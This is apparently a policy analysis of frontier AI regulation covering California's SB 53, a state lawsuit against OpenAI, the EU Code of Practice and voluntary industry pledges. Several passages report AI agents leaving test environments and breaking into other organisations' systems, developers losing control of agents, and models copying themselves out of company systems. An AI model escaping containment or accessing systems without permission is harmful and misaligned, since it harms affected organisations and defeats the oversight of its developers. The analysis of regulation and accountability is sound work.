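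California leaves developers free to choose the wording of their safety policies, but New York's demand for more detail will limit that freedom. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that vague promises do a company little harm elsewhere. A company that has signed the EU Code already has to give European regulators measurable risk tiers, so it gains less from being vague in California. Some employees and business customers also care about safety commitments, although it is unknown how many would leave over vague wording.

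The fine is also too small to explain much. Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of missing a promised deadline, and a 50 per cent chance of being caught and fined the full $1 million if it does. The promise then costs it $50,000 a year in expected fines, a negligible amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. Its lawyers might still object to the promise, because an injured person could use a breach as evidence in a damages claim, where SB 53's cap does not apply.

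### What companies have done since January 2026

KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development. The direction of these changes is consistent with the argument, but their timing and the choice of document fit it poorly.

In April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Competition explains this clause better than SB 53 does.

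Anthropic's best-known retreat, dropping its commitment to pause in February 2026, was a change to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had already separated that policy from its legal duties. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and announced that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond them. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have dropped the commitment because it feared a penalty for breaking its legal framework.

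OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in August after a security failure and the arrival of a more capable model, so this change too could have happened without fear of a penalty.

The separate compliance documents are better evidence that the laws have changed company behaviour. *The Compliance Moat* (2026), a commercial analysis by Tech Jacks Solutions, reports that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, the day after the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0. A company with two documents can keep its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one and give the state only what the law requires. That would reduce its legal exposure without visibly weakening its promises.

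The legal documents companies have published so far can promise more than their voluntary policies. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' commercial analysis, OpenAI's legal document covers harmful manipulation, a risk that its Preparedness Framework did not address when METR compared company policies in December 2025. The EU Code lists manipulation, so a legal requirement seems to have widened what OpenAI covers. Tech Jacks Solutions also calls the document unenforceable under any current regulation. That cannot be right if OpenAI uses it as its framework under SB 53, because the state can penalise a breach of that framework whatever the company calls it.

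The split leaves open whether a company can be penalized for breaking promises in its voluntary policy. SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking promises in its "frontier AI framework", and a company would presumably argue that its voluntary policy is a different document. The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid because it covers anything material that a developer says about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A company that misdescribed its practices in a voluntary policy could therefore still be liable.

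### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

Six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as "High" for cyberattack under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework called for safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its operators, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

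OpenAI disputed the claim. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and the ability to work on its own for long periods. It had found in testing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, so it concluded that the requirement did not apply. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's blog post *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, replied that OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan instead of blaming the wording.

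The disagreement is over one condition in OpenAI's own framework. If the condition required both High cyber ability and autonomy, OpenAI complied, provided its tests for autonomy were sound. If High cyber ability was enough, it probably did not. Because the state would have to prove a violation, unclear wording helps the company that drafted it. Courts interpret ambiguous insurance policies against the insurer, and a legislature could write the same rule into a frontier AI law, though SB 53 does not include one.

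Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a developer must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nine months later, it sued OpenAI over different conduct, under much older laws.

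### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It arose from the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents, and was the first suit by a state over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two claims, neither of them under SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code.

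SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a plaintiff can use the violation of another statute to show that a business practice was unlawful. But International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), which goes through each claim, reports that the unfair-competition claim is based instead on misleading statements about safety and on letting agents enter other people's systems without permission.

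In its deception claim, the state says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. But the state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already left the test environment, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 penalises the same kind of failure when the policy is a developer's published framework.

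To win on this point, the state has to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. That makes the claim easier to bring than one for ordinary fraud, and SB 53's exception for good-faith statements does not apply to it. OpenAI can still argue that its assurances were accurate when it made them, or that it had openly warned about the dangers of its models.

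Courts also tend to excuse general boasts that no reasonable person would rely on. A company is unlikely to be held liable for saying it takes safety seriously, but a court can check a claim that it monitors every test. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to word their policies vaguely, much as SB 53 does. SB 53 at least requires large developers to publish a framework and report on their models, so they cannot stay silent.

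Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The "80 known incidents" Bonta has spoken of are these self-reported cases, and not all of them were attacks on outsiders.

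In September, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered. Other companies may see the lawsuit as a reason to disclose less. But withholding information is also risky, since the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state complains OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted communications.

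OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations had brought a private case under the same Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks a court order rather than money.

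The state is seeking an order changing how OpenAI develops and tests its models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At the maximum, 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million penalty, and courts can find a large number of violations under this law. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The company had distributed its misleading material very widely. It is uncertain whether a court would count OpenAI's statements about internal testing in a similar way.

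In its nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value. This argument does not depend on what OpenAI promised, so a company cannot protect itself from it by writing a looser framework. The state's difficulty is persuading a court that nuisance law, which is most familiar from physical hazards, covers software testing. A helpful precedent is a 2017 decision in which a California appeal court upheld a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers.

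No court had ruled on either claim by 17 November. Bonta repeated the accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Other states can use similar laws without passing a frontier AI statute. Florida's Attorney General had already sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on its users. He sued under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and also asked the court to end an alleged public nuisance.

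## A code written with industry under a statute: the EU Code of Practice

In California, each large AI developer writes its own safety rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. In the European Union, legislators put broad duties in the AI Act, and independent experts worked with industry and other interested groups to write a single code that explains how any developer can meet them. CSIS says legislators chose this approach, known as co-regulation, because generative AI was too new for them to write detailed rules into the statute.

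The two arrangements also differ in what counts as a violation. The Commission can fine a developer only for breaching the Act, so a departure from the Code matters mainly as evidence of a breach. A common code also stops a company from reducing its legal exposure by loosening the wording, because no company can edit the text alone. But a developer that signs the Code still writes its own safety framework and decides how much risk it will accept.

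### From the Act to the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for frontier models. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect them against theft and attack. The Act gives little detail on which tests to run, how strong the security must be, or how much risk is too much.

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that fill in this detail. The deadline was 2 May 2025, and the Commission could impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August. Companies therefore had a reason to help write the Code, since the Commission would otherwise write the rules without them. The Code came out on 10 July, after the first date but before the second. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was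 an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Signing is voluntary, but the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. The Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a European harmonised standard, which is a technical norm that a standards body writes at the Commission's request. This protection is weaker than the "presumption of conformity" that the Act reserves for harmonised standards, under which regulators assume that a company following the standard obeys the law. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) overstates the benefit of the Code by calling it a presumption of conformity. Signatories mostly gain by knowing in advance what the AI Office will look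 for. They may also pay smaller fines, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the safety and security chapter under Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, with six vice-chairs. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they describe themselves as having experience in industry, academia and policymaking, and date their appointment to nine months before the final text. AI Frontiers puts the number of companies, academics and other groups that gave feedback at more than 1,400. (Its author, Henry Papadatos, was one of them.)

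The chairs issued drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each. In each round, model developers were invited to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone, because they were the companies that would have to follow the Code. The chairs needed to know what developers could do, and few outsiders could have told them. But the workshops also let developers argue for weaker measures without their critics in the room.

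It is hard to say which side gained from the changes between drafts. The chairs had considered including key performance indicators, which would measure whether a company was keeping a commitment. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left them out and relied on sharper reporting commitments. That draft had 16 commitments for developers of systemic-risk models, and the final safety chapter has ten. Some commitments were merged, so the count is a poor measure of how much the chairs conceded.

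### The dispute over outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them do it themselves. The March 2025 draft of the code went further, calling for signatories to obtain an independent outside assessment before releasing a model, unless the model was sufficiently safe, and to help outside researchers study it after release.

Companies objected that requiring outside evaluation went beyond the Act, according to CSIS. Their argument was reasonable, since a code that explains how to meet a duty should not create a new one. In the chairs' favour, Article 55 calls for evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and a developer's own tests may fall short of that unless someone independent repeats them. Bengio answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". This is a reason to want outside evaluation, but it doesn't settle whether the Act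 allowed the chairs to require it.

The final text kept the requirement and the exceptions for similarly safe models and for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could have been very wide, because few organisations can test a frontier model for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a company could make its search fail by offering poor terms. The Code limits this by calling for an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A company that still finds nobody must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

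American legislators gave up more. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill, and New York's removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act. The drafting procedure may explain some of the difference. The chairs in Brussels did not need a legislative majority for each measure, and a company that disliked the result could only refuse to sign. Companies still had some leverage, because a code without signatories would have been of little use to the Commission.

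The Commission now talks about external testing as if the statute itself required it. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission enforces the Act on that reading, it will require the testing that companies objected to in 2025 even from developers that did not sign the code.

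### From framework to model report

A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework, which it sends to the AI Office. The company must define the framework's risk tiers by what a model can do, and say in advance which tiers it considers acceptable.

The framework also names who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight by someone at the top, ownership of each risk by a manager, support and monitoring by a specialist team, and assurance by someone else who checks that the system works. The company must give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. The Code goes further here than most companies' own frameworks, which had no role for internal auditors. But it was vague enough that the Commission published this report, with a detailed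 checklist, 15 months after the Code.

The company then identifies the risks of each model. The Code names four that every signatory must consider, and the company must examine the model's tendencies and the tools it can use as well as its abilities. The company then analyzes the risks by combining tests of the model with forecasts and other outside information. It must also build a risk model, which traces the steps by which the AI model could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. According to AI Frontiers, most companies had previously only compared test scores with a capability threshold.

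Suppose, for example, that a developer expects 200 criminal groups a year to try to use its model to attack hospitals. It estimates that 5 per cent of them will get past the model's refusals, and that one in ten of those will carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed. The expected result is 200 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one additional attack a year. If better refusals let only 1 per cent through, the estimate falls to one additional attack every five years. The model would score the same on a capability test before and after the improvement, because its underlying ability has not changed.

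In this example, the company guesses all three inputs and also decides whether one attack in five years is acceptable. AI Frontiers contrasts this with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration itself sets the limit at less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. The Code allows estimates in words or rough categories instead of numbers, so a developer can meet this part of it without committing to a figure that others could check.

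If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the analysis until the risk is acceptable. It must also set a security goal specifying which attackers it can keep away from the weights. METR notes that these include at least outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. Under the Code, insiders include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

Before the model goes on sale in the EU, the company sends the AI Office a model report. It describes the model and how it is meant to work, explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, and records the safeguards and any outside evaluation. After release, the company should bring in outside evaluators at least every six months for its most capable models. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks on any unresolved serious incident and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

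Most of this paperwork goes only to the regulator. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish both documents, with redactions. European officials therefore receive much more detail than Californian ones, but the public may learn more from a company's Californian filings.

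### Meta, xAI and the value of a signature

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others are small firms for which the safety chapter doesn't matter in practice. The list includes no large Chinese developer, nor does it include NVIDIA or G42, although both have published their own frameworks.

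Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would slow the development of frontier AI in Europe. The dispute over outside evaluators gives some support to his claim that the Code goes beyond the Act. His complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because Meta has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs, and without the Code it has less guidance on how to meet them.

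xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, later the same month. The company said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. So the chapter that deals with catastrophic risk, which is the part closest to companies' own frameworks, was the part xAI could accept.

| Choice | Safety duties (Article 55) | Transparency and copyright duties (Article 53) |
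|---|---|---|
| Sign the whole Code, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code |
| Sign the safety chapter only, as xAI did | Can rely on the Code | Must show other adequate means |
| Decline to sign, as Meta did | Must show other adequate means | Must show other adequate means |

In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a non-signatory show that it complies by comparing its own methods with the Code's measures. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Meta can thus use different methods, but it will probably have to explain each difference.

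### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the rules took effect a year earlier, enforcement does not begin until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The Commission's powers increase in steps. It can ask a developer for documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can test the model under Article 92. Article 93 lets it require a developer to fix a problem, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover once that turnover passes €500 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes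 a further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, which covers how developers must provide that access and how they can defend themselves before they are fined.

So far the Commission has used the first step. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and is more likely to have seen the letters. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

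OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and the questions touched on their agents' break-ins at other organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. The AI Office sent both companies a second set of questions on 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them were in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed since.

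Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, a duty to report incidents won't reveal the ones developers haven't noticed. She also said the Commission could open investigations. By early December, it had announced no fine under these rules.

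The AI Office may struggle to take on several large companies at once. It had around 125 employees in October, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Before enforcement began, only about 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It also took the EU months to get Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, after the US government restricted exports of it. The power to demand access to a model is less useful when a foreign government controls whether the developer may grant it.

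### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The break-ins expose what may be a gap in the law, though this is disputed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers read this as excluding tests like the ones the agents escaped from. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development.

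The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The Act's preamble gives this view some support. It exempts a developer's purely internal use of a model only if that use does not affect people's rights, and a cyberattack on another organisation could affect them. But a preamble cannot override the definition in the binding text, and no court has ruled on the question.

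If the lawyers are right, the Commission could still act over the security of models already on sale or over misleading answers to its questions, but it could not fine a developer for letting an unreleased model escape, however much damage it did. Signing the Code would not change this, because the Code only explains duties that the Act imposes. Companies' own frameworks can cover unreleased models. OpenAI's, for example, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level.

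### The Brussels effect

Some people expect the Code to change how companies behave outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules there. If running a separate version for other markets costs more than following the EU's stricter rules everywhere, the company will follow them everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules, which their own companies already obey.

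The Brussels effect depends on what a company can split by region. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a safeguard built into it for European regulators will also protect users in Brazil or Japan. But a company can share a report with the AI Office alone, and it can delay a release or withhold a feature only in Europe. The effect should therefore be stronger for testing and safeguards than for disclosure. AI Frontiers predicted in 2025 that global companies might find it easier to apply the Code everywhere.

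CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model to the other texts it compared. It thinks the first internationally influential document on frontier AI was President Biden's executive order, which also influenced the EU's compute threshold. CSIS argues that American and European texts then developed together because the same companies, academics and civil society groups contributed to both, and some individuals worked on both sides of the Atlantic.

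This account of where the texts came from is persuasive. Company frameworks existed two years before the Code, and the state laws lack the Code's most distinctive features. If American legislators had been copying the Code, they would probably have included harmful manipulation among the risks their laws cover. But the account gives the executive order slightly too much credit, because the European Parliament had already proposed duties for developers of foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models, in June 2023.

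CSIS's argument applies less to what companies did once the Code existed, which is what Bradford's theory mainly predicts. Companies' treatment of manipulation is better evidence for the EU's influence. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger in its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, dropped persuasion in April 2025, and then covered the related risk of manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code appeared. The timing doesn't prove that the Code caused these changes, since Google may have had its own reasons and NVIDIA covers manipulation without having signed the Code.

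These are changes to documents, and a company can write a worldwide document but run the extra tests only where a regulator asks for them. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety and security work lines up with the Code. A company could publish such a description whether or not it had changed its practices. The most informative case would be a model that a signatory sells only outside the EU. If the company still tested that model for manipulation and brought in outside evaluators every six months, that would be good evidence that European rules were shaping its conduct where they have no legal force.

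## Voluntary pledges made while regulation is possible

A company that signs the EU Code of Practice already has duties under the AI Act, and the Code explains how to meet them. AI companies have also made governments safety promises that no law required. Keeping such a promise takes money and staff time, and critics can hold the company to it. One reason to make it anyway is that it might prevent a stricter law.

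### When a pledge pays

Suppose a law would cost a company F, and keeping a voluntary pledge would cost it c. The chance of the law passing is p without the pledge and q with it. If the company makes no pledge, it can expect to pay p × F on average. If it does, it can expect to pay c + q × F. The pledge is therefore the cheaper choice when

c < (p − q) × F

If a law would cost a company $100 million, and a pledge would cut the law's chance of passing from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, the pledge would reduce the company's expected cost from $40 million to $10 million. The pledge is therefore worth making if it costs less than $30 million.

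A pledge that costs a company very little can be worth making even if it has only a small effect on legislators. If the company already does what it promises, c is close to zero, while each percentage point off the chance of the law is worth $1 million. Companies therefore have a good reason to promise things they already do.

Companies also have a reason to leave pledging to others, because a law would apply to the whole industry. Suppose ten companies could reduce the chance of a law to 10 per cent by pledging together, and the chance would be 12 per cent if one of them stayed out. That company would save money by staying out if the pledge cost it more than $2 million, even though all ten would gain from a joint pledge that cost each of them up to $30 million. Someone therefore has to persuade the reluctant companies to sign.

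When every company signs a pledge, people who might demand a law also seem less likely to do so. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, in the *American Political Science Review*, describes experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. Nobody has shown the same for AI, and the public may trust AI companies more or less than it trusts polluters.

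### Whether the public gains

A pledge that blocks a law is not necessarily bad for the public. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models such pledges in three steps. First, companies decide how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then see the result and decide whether it is worth organising and lobbying for a law. If they do, companies lobby against them, and the outcome determines how strict the law is.

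In a simplified example with invented numbers, a law would be worth $50 million to consumers, and winning it would cost them $20 million, for a net gain of $30 million. If companies voluntarily adopt restraints worth slightly more than $30 million, the law would add less than the $20 million it would cost to win. Consumers drop the campaign and end up slightly better off than if they had fought. Companies avoid both the stricter law and the expense of opposing it. Under the right conditions, self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the costs of political influence are counted.

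Maxwell and colleagues also used data on toxic chemical releases to look for the threat's effect, with membership in conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. This supports the idea that companies restrain themselves to avoid a law, but the researchers did not test whether the public did as well as it would have under a law.

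The favorable result depends on consumers being able to see what companies do, and on companies being unable to reverse it after the campaign for a law has faded. If the companies in the example delivered only half of what they promised, consumers would get $15 million, half of what the campaign would have brought them. The result also assumes that the people at risk are the ones who decide whether to lobby. Frontier AI fits these assumptions badly. Most AI safeguards are inside the company, where they are harder for outsiders to check than a factory's emissions. Companies can also rewrite their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause development. And a catastrophe could hurt people in countries whose voters have no influence over the developer.

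The model also leaves out companies that lobby for bad laws. De Bettignies and Robinson find that companies sometimes profit by lobbying for inefficient rules and then acting as good citizens where those rules fall short. In their model, corporate responsibility can raise or lower public welfare, depending on how much it costs to capture the political process.

### When the pledge becomes the draft

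A pledge can also make a law more likely. It gives legislators a text to start from, and companies that have publicly promised a safeguard can hardly argue that it is impossible to provide.

Companies may gain from a pledge even if it makes a law more likely, because a law based on their pledge will probably be milder than one that legislators write from scratch. The pledge is worthwhile if it costs less than the resulting reduction in the expected cost of regulation. Suppose it raises the chance of a law from 40 to 80 per cent but lowers the law's cost from $100 million to $20 million. The expected cost of regulation then falls from $40 million to $16 million, so the pledge is worthwhile if it costs less than $24 million.

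A signature therefore reveals little about whether a company wants to prevent a law or shape it, but what happens afterwards is more informative. If pledges help prevent laws, support for legislation should fade once companies have signed, and companies should relax their efforts when a law becomes less likely. If pledges help shape laws, their contents should appear in later rules. Four pledges made since 2023 provide some evidence on both possibilities.

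### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording of the commitments. The companies promised to test their models with internal and external red teams, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer.

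Signing the pledge required little of the companies. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it applied to none of the products they were selling. The September version covered models more powerful than the best one each signatory had at the time.

The companies that made the commitments in July 2023 said they would keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force, and some of the commitments became compulsory within months. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, built on the commitments, according to a White House statement in UPI's *White House announces new AI actions as Apple signs on* (2024). FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* describes how the government used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies with large models hand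 over information about their safety measures.

The commitments therefore did not deter the president or California's legislature, which passed SB 1047 in 2024, though the governor vetoed it. Congress passed no law on frontier AI, but it has failed to agree on AI legislation for years, with and without pledges, so its inaction is weak evidence that the companies' pledges prevented regulation.

A federal rule became less likely when Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal the executive order, won the 2024 election. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only some, including Inflection AI, said they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. This is roughly what one would expect if companies had signed to avoid regulation, but it is weak evidence. A company can keep a promise without talking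 about it, and the incoming president's hostility to Biden's AI policy was a good reason to keep quiet.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu in China. Four more companies joined later.

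The European Parliament had approved the AI Act two months earlier, so the companies could no longer prevent a law in Europe, but they could still influence its details. Their central promise, to publish a safety framework, later became part of the EU Code and California's SB 53. Legislators may have taken the idea directly from the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written. But the summit still made it harder to argue that only a few unusually cautious companies could produce such a document.

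The Seoul commitments probably changed company behaviour more than the White House commitments did. Under them, companies promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By METR's count, most frameworks appeared after the Seoul summit. The SB 1047 debate and the drafting of the EU Code may also have led companies to publish sooner, but the public deadline gave the late ones a particular reason to finish.

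### The White House accord of September 2026

The next White House pledge came from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traces it to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which draws on Gold's reporting, adds that Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and that they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles that the big AI companies could all accept before they next met President Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped recruit them.

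On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Meta, Nvidia, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

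The six companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for parts of each layer. The table combines these dates, as listed by the broadcaster CNA (2026), with the promises described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Date set on 3 December |
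|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
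| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that faults are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Each company is due to hire an auditor a month before its deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. Unless the companies finish early, their auditors will begin before the standards they check against are settled. This may give the auditors some influence over the standards, which would be useful if they are independent enough to press for strict ones.

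The accord committed most of its signatories to little that was new. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Four of the six had also accepted outside evaluation by signing the safety chapter of the EU Code. Meta and Nvidia had not, so agreeing to an outside audit was a bigger step for them. Under the accord, however, each company hires its own auditor, and no regulator reviews the choice.

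It is harder to say what law the companies might have feared. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. A federal law was therefore unlikely in the following months. But the signatories had recently disclosed break-ins by their own models, several states had passed frontier AI laws, and the November election could change Congress, as it then did. A pledge that required almost nothing of the companies would have been worth making even if it only slightly affected what the next Congress did.

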